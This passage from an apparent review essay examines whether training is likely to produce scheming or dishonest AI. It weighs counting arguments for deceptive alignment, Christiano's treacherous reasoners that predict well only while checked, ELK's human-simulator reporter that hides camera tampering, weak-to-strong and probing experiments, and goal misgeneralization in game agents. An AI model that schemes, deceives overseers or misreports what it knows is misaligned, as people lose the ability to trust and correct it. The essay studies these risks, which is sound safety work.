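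Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat every orientation of a die as equally likely, we should expect dice to rest on their corners. If we divide the future into "it happens" and "it does not", every event has a probability of 50%. The principle works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair, but nobody has designed training to draw evenly from a list of goals. Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument and several related ones, and put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

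The addition example refutes any argument that treats all the rules that fit D as equally probable, but it gives less support to a figure as low as 0.1%. A held-out test would have exposed the rules that training avoided in that example, but it would not expose a schemer or the snow rule for huskies. When several models would all pass the held-out tests, success at addition doesn't show which of them training is more likely to produce.

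Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on one set of examples predicts performance on a rather different set very well, across many tasks and types of network. This is good evidence about ordinary changes in the input, but none of these models had a reason to behave differently on the second set. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. This tendency is real, but it cannot be very strong in a language model, which may have to reverse its answer when a user inserts the word "not".

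### Weighing the goals instead of counting them

Carlsmith does not rely on the strict count either. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously until someone explains why training would avoid them all. He compares this to guessing where a man had dinner in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing the man's tastes, it would be odd to feel sure that he did not eat Chinese food.

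Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy version would also have led people to expect memorization. Carlsmith agrees, but thinks that expectation would have been reasonable before anyone had trained large networks. People then had reason to drop it once they saw how trained networks behaved, just as they would drop a guess based on restaurant numbers after learning that Bob loves Mexican food. To use that experience as evidence against scheming, one would have to name a property that successful models share and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but schemers may also have simple goals.

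Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope counted input-output rules when they should have counted programs. His example is a set of points on a straight line. Only one input-output rule is the line, while countless others match the points and treat other inputs arbitrarily, so counting rules predicts that a learner will fail to generalize. Counting programs gives the opposite prediction. Suppose the learner is choosing among all computer files of 8,000 bits, a program for the line takes 200 bits, and a table of the points takes 3,000. The computer ignores whatever follows the line program, so 2⁷⁸⁰⁰ files implement the line. Only 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ files begin with the table, even counting every possible treatment of the other inputs, so the files that implement the line outnumber them by a factor of 2²⁸⁰⁰.

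Belrose objected to treating a neural network as a file, because training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. On this view, the weight of each rule should come from the actual distribution of starting parameters. Belrose might add that anyone who uses that distribution has given up indifference altogether. Hubinger did not object to counting over parameters, but he did not think anyone understood them well enough to do it.

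The two sides are thus closer than their titles suggest. If all the models under comparison fit D equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(unintended | D) / P(intended | D) = Σ P(h) over unintended models h / Σ P(h) over intended models h.

The number of goals determines only the number of terms in each sum, and the size of the terms matters just as much. Suppose that 2⁴⁰ different long-term goals would lead to scheming, that each takes 50 bits to specify, and that the extra reasoning takes another 20 bits. With a prior that halves for each bit, the schemers' total weight is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁷⁰, or 2⁻³⁰. If the intended goal also takes 50 bits, its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, and schemers are favoured by about a million to one. If training has made the intended goal so prominent that 10 bits are enough, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰, and it is favoured by about a million to one, even though the number of scheming goals is the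 same.

In the first kind of situation, Hubinger says we are some number of bits "underwater", here 20. He thinks developers could perhaps close a gap of 10 bits with fairly simple changes to training, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require a completely different method. He does not know which is closer to the truth.

The weighted argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the weights in real training, including the effects of pretraining. Random sampling can provide this estimate for tiny networks, but not for a large language model. The argument also requires an explanation of why a bias that helps networks learn the right rule for addition would make them less likely to learn the intended rule about goals.

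Readers were still debating this in comments on Belrose and Pope's essay in 2025 or later. One pointed out that counting works for lottery tickets because each ticket has the same chance of winning. When a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Another reader answered that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, the unwanted outcomes still outweighed the wanted ones. The first reader asked why the same reasoning would not also rule out assistants that follow instructions in languages that their instruction-following training did not include.

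A third reply pointed out the main difference between the two cases, which is that a wrong rule for addition gives wrong sums, whereas a sufficiently capable schemer gives right answers whatever its goal. The same reader conceded that the count is negligible evidence of danger if models capable of scheming are not a realistic prospect for other reasons. So the argument cannot show by itself that such models will appear, but it can suggest what their goals might be if they do.

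### Universal priors and finite data

Christiano's argument, which he published in 2020, begins with learners that can represent almost any pattern. The theoretical version of such a learner uses a universal prior. Let x be a sequence of observations, such as a list of questions with their answers, and let P(x) be the probability that the prior P gives to the sequence. Then P is universal if for every computable prior Q, meaning one that some program could calculate, there is a constant c > 0 such that

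P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every x.

The constant can depend on Q but not on x. To see what this guarantees, charge a predictor log₂(1/p) bits whenever it gave probability p to what actually happened. The total charge for a sequence is then log₂(1/P(x)), and the definition implies

log₂(1/P(x)) ≤ log₂(1/Q(x)) + log₂(1/c).

P's total log loss exceeds Q's by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 1,000 bits, or an average of 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. With enough data, the learner's choice of universal prior therefore hardly matters.

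It can matter a lot when data is limited. A thousand bits would allow P to give the right answer a probability of only 1 in 1,024 a hundred times in a row, even if Q predicted every answer with certainty. The definition does not restrict when these errors occur, so all of them could come after D ends.

Missing labels make the problem worse, because the guarantee for universal priors assumes that the learner sees each answer before predicting the next. Suppose that after training, the intended rule has a probability of 1/1,024, and the rest belongs to an alternative that gives a different answer to every question in D*. Revealing the right answer to the first question would rule out the alternative and limit the learner's total log loss to 10 bits. If nobody reveals any answers, the learner gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,024 on every question, and the errors continue for as long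 as people use it.

### A prior inside the prior

In Christiano's account, a belief about the world can enter a universal prior directly, as a simple program that describes the world and predicts from the description. It can also enter indirectly, through a program that itself acts as a prior and works out its own predictions.

He illustrates the indirect route with a badly designed programming language in which a program does nothing useful unless every character appears ten times in a row. Suppose the best description of some data would take 1,000 characters in a sensible language, and so 10,000 in this one. If an interpreter for the sensible language takes 500 characters, it would take 5,000 in the bad one, but the description could then be written in its normal 1,000. The total is 6,000, so the shortest explanation of the data is the interpreter followed by the description in the sensible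 language.

A program that reasons could play the same role as the interpreter. Christiano argues that choosing programs at random is a poor way to form beliefs, even in a good language, because an intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could do better just by thinking. For example, it could rule out every hypothesis that fails to explain why the agent exists, or under which the agent's actions make no difference. This would exclude most programs and leave more probability for the real world.

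Whether the indirect route wins depends on how long the reasoner's program is. Let ℓ be its length in bits and Q_R the prior that it arrives at by thinking. The indirect explanation of the data x is favoured when

ℓ + log₂(1/Q_R(x)) < log₂(1/P_direct(x)),

where P_direct(x) is the probability that x gets from direct explanations. Suppose that the direct explanation costs 5,000 bits. A reasoner that takes 2,000 bits to write and then needs 1,500 more to account for the data costs only 3,500, so it is ahead by 1,500 bits. If the reasoner took 4,000 bits to write, the direct explanation would win by 500.

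Christiano expects the inequality to hold for realistic data, but he has not measured either side. His more practical example is a system that learns to answer informal questions in ordinary language. He thinks an agent that reasons about how people use language may be easier to specify than all the facts about usage.

He has two concerns about such reasoners. One is that the simplest version of "make good predictions" may not extend to every question people care about. For example, a reasoner selected for forecasting next month's prices has never needed to be right about whether a policy will leave people better off in fifty years. The other concern is treachery. Many goals would lead a reasoner to predict well while people check its predictions, and some of these goals may be easier to specify than a sincere interest in prediction. A reasoner with one of these goals might do something catastrophic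 when the checks stop.

The concern about treachery depends on the variety of possible goals, so it has the same main weakness as the counting argument. Even if training finds a reasoner, proponents still have to show that reasoners with other aims have more total weight than those that simply predict. The concern about untested questions does not depend on hidden aims.

### From ideal induction to neural networks

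The standard example of a universal prior is Solomonoff induction, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Belrose and Pope point out that no real machine can carry it out, and say that neural networks look nothing like it. A network of fixed size can represent only a limited set of rules, so it cannot satisfy the inequality for every computable Q. The theorems about universal priors therefore do not apply to it.

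Christiano's argument does not depend on the theorems. It requires only that, among the rules a network can represent, one that reasons its way to a better prior should have an advantage over one that describes the world directly. Limited computation is a more serious obstacle, because he assumes a reasoner with enough time to think, but a network performs a fixed number of steps for each word it produces. Training could store the conclusions of long reasoning in the parameters, but a network that only looked them up would be closer to describing the world directly, though Christiano accepts that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of rule. The obstacle is smaller for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because they have much more time.

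There is also some evidence that networks learn priors of their own. Wen and colleagues tested checkpoints that either continued a sequence or did the arithmetic. The checkpoints' parameters did not change as they read the examples, so they had acquired their preference between the two rules in pretraining. This is a modest example of one prior producing another, and it does not show that the learned prior is better than the original, let alone that it has aims.

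Belrose and Pope add that the human brain's language area predicts language very well without secretly working towards anything else. Hubinger instead compares the model to the whole cortex and its training process to the brain's built-in reward system. He thinks people do sometimes deceive that system, and he mentions antidepressants as a way they deliberately alter it. Nobody knows whether a trained network is more like the language area or the whole cortex, so neither comparison settles much.

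### Whether aligned and unaligned systems suffer equally

Christiano raises a different objection to his own argument, which is that a poor prior might handicap safe and unsafe systems equally, since both will use neural networks if those are the best available method. He thinks the handicap is unequal because systems with simple goals may never need to answer the questions on which the prior does badly. For example, a system that only accumulates money gets regular feedback on whether it has more, while one meant to serve people's long-term interests has to judge what those interests are and may never get feedback on whether it was right.

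This asymmetry is plausible, but it could easily be smaller than he fears. A system that sought power over several decades would also have to answer questions with little feedback, such as whether its allies would eventually turn on it. The handicap is unequal only to the extent that a system with simple goals can check the answers it needs along the way.

Christiano calls the two concerns "huge obstructions from a theoretical perspective" but is unsure how serious they are in practice, though he sees a reasonable chance that they will cause real trouble. He also has a methodological reason for pursuing the problem. If a learner's prior is worse than one it can learn, the learned one tends to take over, and designers who try to prevent this will always be working against the pressure for better predictions. He would rather start with a better prior, which is the aim of imitative generalization.

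Later assessments have not resolved his doubt. Belrose and Pope think reasoning about Solomonoff induction is irrelevant to neural networks. Hubinger still defended the formal style of argument in 2024, but said he expected experiments to help more than theory in settling how likely deception is. Carlsmith also considers experiments the most promising source of evidence.

### What pretraining on human text changes

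Much of this theory describes a learner that starts with no knowledge of people, whereas a pretrained model may already have the concepts that the intended goal requires. Carlsmith estimates that if a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model's capacity. This weakens the argument that the intended goal is too complicated for training to find.

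In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton bases a more optimistic case on this order of training. He expects developers to continue with unsupervised pretraining and then train models to follow directions within ethical limits. Deceptive alignment would require several properties at once, including goal-directed behaviour, and he puts the chance of this below 1% by default. The estimate depends on training staying roughly as he describes it, so it doesn't cover a system that developers train for a long time to achieve distant results.

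Hubinger also considers purely pretrained models less likely to be deceptive, because predicting text is a simple enough objective that training may be able to instil it exactly. He worries more about models that developers then fine-tune to win human approval, because that objective is much more complicated, and by then the model has been trained on a great deal of text about machine learning and may understand its own training.

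Pretraining therefore makes both the intended goal and the knowledge needed for scheming easier to reach, so its net effect on the odds of scheming is uncertain. It does less to address Christiano's concern about questions that nobody can check. Pretraining trains a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so it can bring the network's prior closer to human beliefs without favouring the truth where people are wrong.

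## Honest answers and predictions of human answers

Suppose developers want a model to answer questions truthfully, including questions that no person can answer. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people answer reliably, using their answers as labels, and hope that it will be equally truthful about everything else. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. It is probably the clearest AI safety example of the argument, because we can describe both the intended model and a plausible unintended one, and we know which questions they would answer differently.

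### Two policies that fit the same answers

Christiano imagines an AI system that invests its owner's money and also answers questions about the world. Suppose it buys a stock because it expects a merger, and it expects the merger because executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month. The owner would like to hear about both the merger and the talks. Under the intended policy, the system answers honestly and as well as it can, so any information it uses to invest also informs its answers. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer gets a low loss in training. If the loss measures agreement with human answers, this means predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people get right, but can differ on all the others.

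A schemer would follow the instrumental policy as long as doing so served its aims. But a model could also follow it without any long-term goal, because it learned during training to predict the labels people would write. Doubts about whether networks have goals therefore do little to weaken this concern.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, make the distinction more precise with the example of a vault protecting a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, and its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while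 the footage still looks fine. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have forecast what the camera would show afterwards.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations in which people can be sure what happened. Two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

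- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the forecast footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief grabs the diamond in view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the theft leaves no visible trace, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same point with two worlds, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a hacked camera hides the theft. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because the observations are identical.

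Christiano and colleagues reject any training method for which they can describe a plausible failure, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. Their example therefore shows that training could produce the human simulator, but they do not estimate how likely this is. The likelihood depends on which of the two reporters the inductive bias favours, and on whether both really fit the labels equally well.

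### Which policy is simpler

The optimistic view is that an honest reporter is simpler than a human simulator. The predictor already represents what is happening, so an honest reporter only has to translate that representation, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason and run it for every question. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight and consider adding a complexity penalty to the training loss to strengthen the preference for simpler policies.

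They object that the complexity of translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. The human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the direct translator may have to become more complex as the predictor's representation moves further from human concepts. For example, reporting how many people are in a room would take little translation if the predictor tracked solid objects, and more if it tracked molecules, atoms or fields.

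They give an example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and the length of this description grows in proportion to the object's size. A human simulator has to store only people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly under the example's assumptions. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

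A model may also get much of the human simulator for free. An AI system that deals with people has to predict them anyway, and it could reuse that ability to answer questions. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, puts this in terms of description length. Let W be the model's knowledge of the world, f⁺ an honest translation from W into language, and f⁻ a procedure that looks up in W what a person would reply. Both fit D perfectly. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the honest version is more probable when

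C(f⁺ | W) < C(f⁻ | W),

where C(f | W) is the number of bits needed to specify f for a model that already contains W.

The lookup procedure can treat a question as a string of characters, find the conclusion about how a person would answer it, and output that answer, without connecting the word "diamond" to anything. The honest translation, f⁺, has to make that connection, so it is longer if it has to start from nothing. But a model that represents people well should also represent how their words relate to things, and f⁺ could reuse that representation. The two procedures might then be about equally long.

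Borrowing would not work in two situations. If W represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from it. If W represents people as reasoners with particular biases, the simplest way to borrow their use of language may also copy their biases, and f⁺ would then repeat human mistakes as f⁻ does.

Pretraining helps language models learn both to answer honestly and to predict human answers, because human writing shows what people say as well as what their words refer to. Wen and colleagues also found that checkpoints from a single training run alternated between favouring truth and favouring plausibility. Simplicity is therefore not a clear guide to which policy these models will learn.

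### What predictable errors are worth

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits D better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Suppose D contains a million yes-or-no questions and the labellers get 1% of them wrong, always in ways that a perfect model of the labellers would predict. Consider an honest policy that always has the right answer and is calibrated, which here means that it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 because 99% of the labels match it. Its average log loss per question is

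0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits,

which adds up to about 81,000 bits over the million questions. A perfect predictor of the labellers gives every label a probability of 1 and loses nothing. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, it is therefore more probable than the honest policy as long as its description is less than 81,000 bits longer. That is about 10 kilobytes, or the size of a plain-text essay of some 10,000 characters.

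The advantage grows with the amount of data. Ten million questions with the same error rate would allow 810,000 extra bits. Cleaner labels reduce the advantage, but even if the labellers made only one mistake in 10,000, it would still be about 1,500 bits over a million questions. It disappears only if there are no predictable errors, and then the choice between the policies depends on the prior again.

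A held-out test labelled by the same people makes the problem worse, because the honest policy scores 99% and the predictor of the labellers scores 100%. Developers who select models by test score will therefore select the wrong one. The ink marks on the skin photographs create the same kind of conflict.

The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the human simulator. Real labellers make some careless slips that nobody could predict. If half of the errors were careless slips, the simulator's advantage would fall from 81,000 bits to about 35,000. A realistic simulator would also predict people imperfectly, sometimes expecting a mistake where the labeller was right. The comparison also treats training as Bayesian learning with a prior over descriptions, which is only a rough guide to what gradient descent does.

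A model could also follow a third policy, answering honestly except on a few kinds of question where labellers are reliably wrong. If a short list of labellers' habits covered most of their errors, this patched policy would fit nearly as well as the full simulator and might be much simpler. It would be a milder failure, since the model would remain honest about subjects the patches did not cover. Memorizing individual errors would gain nothing, because specifying which 10,000 of a million questions have wrong labels takes about 81,000 bits, as much as the honest policy's penalty for mispredicting those labels.

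We can therefore be fairly confident that predictable errors push training away from complete honesty, but not that they push it all the way to a human simulator.

### Strong students of weak teachers

An experiment can help to decide between the two policies, answering honestly and predicting human answers, only if they would give different answers in it. Some of the training labels must therefore be wrong, and the experimenters must know the truth. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers met these conditions by using a small model in place of the fallible human labeller.

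The design, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, which makes it the weak teacher. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on labels that the teacher produces, including its mistakes. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it can do. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

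PGR = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and the large model with correct labels 90%, the PGR would be 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of zero.

When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model released four years earlier, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, in which a model learns to judge a chatbot's replies. No method worked consistently in all settings, and the researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend them for practical use.

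The strong student therefore did more than imitate its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its misfit, the degree to which its answers differ from the teacher's. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have no misfit and so no gain.

This experiment separates the truth from the teacher's answers, but not from the answers a person would give. GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but probably on very little that would help it predict the errors of a small fine-tuned classifier. For the student, those errors may have been much like careless slips, which give a simulator no advantage. Human errors might be much easier for a student to imitate, because misconceptions, biases and fashionable opinions appear throughout the text these models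 train on.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train only on easy questions, which people can label almost perfectly, and then test the model on hard ones. This largely removes the advantage that label errors give the simulator. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used linear probes, which score truth with a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They fitted the weights on simple number comparisons and applied the same probe to much harder tasks.

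With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a probe fitted in this way distinguished malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87, even though it had learned only from numbers. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.67. Canavan and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which probes fitted on simple statements still worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

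However, the questions in such tests are hard for the model or the probe, but not for everyone. An expert could identify the malicious commands, so the true answer is also the one an expert would give. Good performance shows that a probe can generalize from easy questions to hard ones, but not how it would perform on questions that experts get wrong.

In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They checked whether probes could still find the right answers in the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. The experiment clearly separates the truth from the model's output, but the errors followed artificial rules the researchers chose, and people could easily verify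 the right answers.

More recent work suggests that such probes still work after substantial further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on an unmodified Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions, none of them trained simply to make errors. On 200 unseen statements, its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, its median detection rate was only 50%. This would be a problem for anyone using it to find rare lies.

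A probe that sorts ordinary statements well may still be measuring something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. More encouragingly, the researchers fitted a second probe to separate falsehoods that people in some historical period believed from those they did not, and its direction in activation space was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. This suggests that the models they studied represent "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true", as a direct translator would need. But the test used falsehoods that people have since discovered. The beliefs that matter for safety are those that people still hold by mistake, and nobody can list those for a test.

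### Labels without people

If human labels invite the model to imitate people, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training examples. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

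U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To compute mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, takes the probability the model assigns to it given all the other labels, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model can recognize. Contradictions are violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right. Without such rules, the search can end with the same label on every example, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

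The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the label to which the model gives the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck early on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or include them in its prompt.

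The table shows test accuracy in per cent for models trained on three kinds of label. The dataset labels are correct answers, except in the task of judging replies, where each label comes from one human annotator.

| Task | Dataset labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
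| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The last task comes closest to what we need because it separates the truth from what a person would say, at least for the people and question tested. Five human annotators identified the bloggers' gender correctly only about 60% of the time, but the researchers knew the correct answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. A model that predicted the annotators' answers would also have scored about 60%, whereas ICM reached 80%.

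The other tasks are less able to separate honest answers from predictions of human answers. In judging replies, the correct answer is by definition the majority view of four people. The makers of the misconceptions test already knew the misconceptions were false, and pretraining text probably contains many corrections of them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average it matched a chatbot trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But another reward model scored the chatbots, so this result measures agreement with that model.

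ICM is also limited to concepts that are already salient to the model, so it can find truth only if truth is one of them. Its inventors demonstrated this limit with a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing suggested this preference to the model, so ICM did no better than guessing.

### Tests of its limits in 2026

Follow-up work has made the original results look less decisive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods came close to training on correct labels for some of the same tasks. For judging replies, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within one percentage point of a prompt with correctly labelled examples. Good performance on that task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the truth.

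They also found a leak in the misconceptions task. The consistency rule revealed which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so if the model recognized one of those answers as obviously false, it could mark the rest as false without any other information about them. They had trouble reproducing ICM, too. On the task of judging replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. They used the same settings as the original study, and other researchers told them of similar problems. The result on the blog posts, which was the best evidence of a model going beyond human judgement, therefore needs independent replication.

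Canavan and colleagues then built datasets in which something other than truth was salient. In one experiment, they paired a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Superficial changes to the text interfered much less. Most methods lost less than 5 points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

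In another experiment, the statements came from a fact-checking website and were labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was about which statements were accurate, almost every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, even though all its training labels were correct. Only ensembles of a certain kind of probe avoided the problem, but neither ensembles nor mixing easy labels with unsupervised training worked reliably across all the tests.

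The methods also did not recognize questions that have no factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, the methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics, so the scores would not have warned a person relying on them.

These tests do separate the truth from a competing answer, and the methods often found the competing answer instead. However, Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and used some artificial mixtures. The imaginary character was also right only half the time. Real people's beliefs usually agree with the truth, so they could be harder to separate from it in practice than the character's answers were in the experiment.

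These failures may occur because coherence is not specific to truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries answer opinion surveys, which shows that the method can pick out a group's views as well as facts. ICM did badly at first for Nigeria, with an accuracy of roughly 50%. Four labels from people raised accuracy by more than 30 points, but the new, more accurate set of labels was less coherent than the old one.

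*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's prior approximates the process that generates the data well. That condition is plausible for questions that the writers of the pretraining text mostly got right, but if they shared a mistake, a coherent set of labels could reproduce it.

### How far checkable questions can take us

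According to Christiano, a large fraction of optimistic machine-learning researchers expect to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. Experiments give this view some support. Strong models do better than the weak teachers they learn from, probes can find right answers in models that give wrong ones, and models seem to represent truth as a distinct direction in their activations. We would not see these results if training on fallible labels always produced a copy of the labeller. Optimists can also argue that a human simulator that predicts experts well is already useful, and would become dangerous only where experts are mistaken and much depends on the answer.

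Accuracy on a set of questions is weak evidence for choosing between policies that would score about the same on them. In the blog post example, suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 right. By Bayes' rule, this result favours a policy that is right 80% of the time over one that copies the annotators and is right 60% of the time by a factor of about 9,400, which is excellent evidence against that particular simulator. Now suppose the model answers 100 questions that experts can check. An honest policy and a simulator of experts would both get nearly all of them right, so the factor is close to 1 however many questions we add.

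Better tests can rule out some better simulators, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter on cases where a human operator tricks other people. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, but the observers happen to think of others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers will then give the wrong answer, and training will correct it because the operator supplies the label.

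But training need not replace that simulator with the direct translator. It could instead produce a simulator of a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. Giving the operator AI assistance would rule out that simulator too, but leave one that uses everything people and their assistants have been able to learn. Christiano and colleagues argue that even imitative generalization does not solve this problem on its own. At each stage the labels contain only what somebody managed to find out, so a simulator of that person fits them perfectly. If the vault's system later tampers with the camera by exploiting a property of transistors that no person understands, such a reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

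## What agents and fine-tuned language models learned from ambiguous training

The human simulator is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real systems on data that several policies fit equally well, then changed the inputs to see which policy each system had learned. The first clear results came from video games, where researchers can easily make the policies behave the same way during training and differently afterwards.

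### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going to the coin.

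The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the enemies and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct throughout training, and the agent kept its skill but used it for a goal its designers had not intended.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved and jumped to the right at random. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand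 wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to promote a proprietary method, which compares unlabelled images from the new levels with the rewards from the old ones. The method produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The training data did not determine which was intended, so a person chose the coin, providing one bit of feedback. Further training then raised the share of coins collected to 71.7%.

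Langosco and colleagues also found that when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the tests, and larger shares helped more. These levels separated the coin from the end of the level, as photographs of huskies on grass separate the dog from the snow.

But an agent can keep following an unwanted rule even when some of its training contradicts it. In another game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

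Two more games show what else can go wrong:

- The agent learned to find a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Nothing in the reward favoured either.
- The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it paid to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

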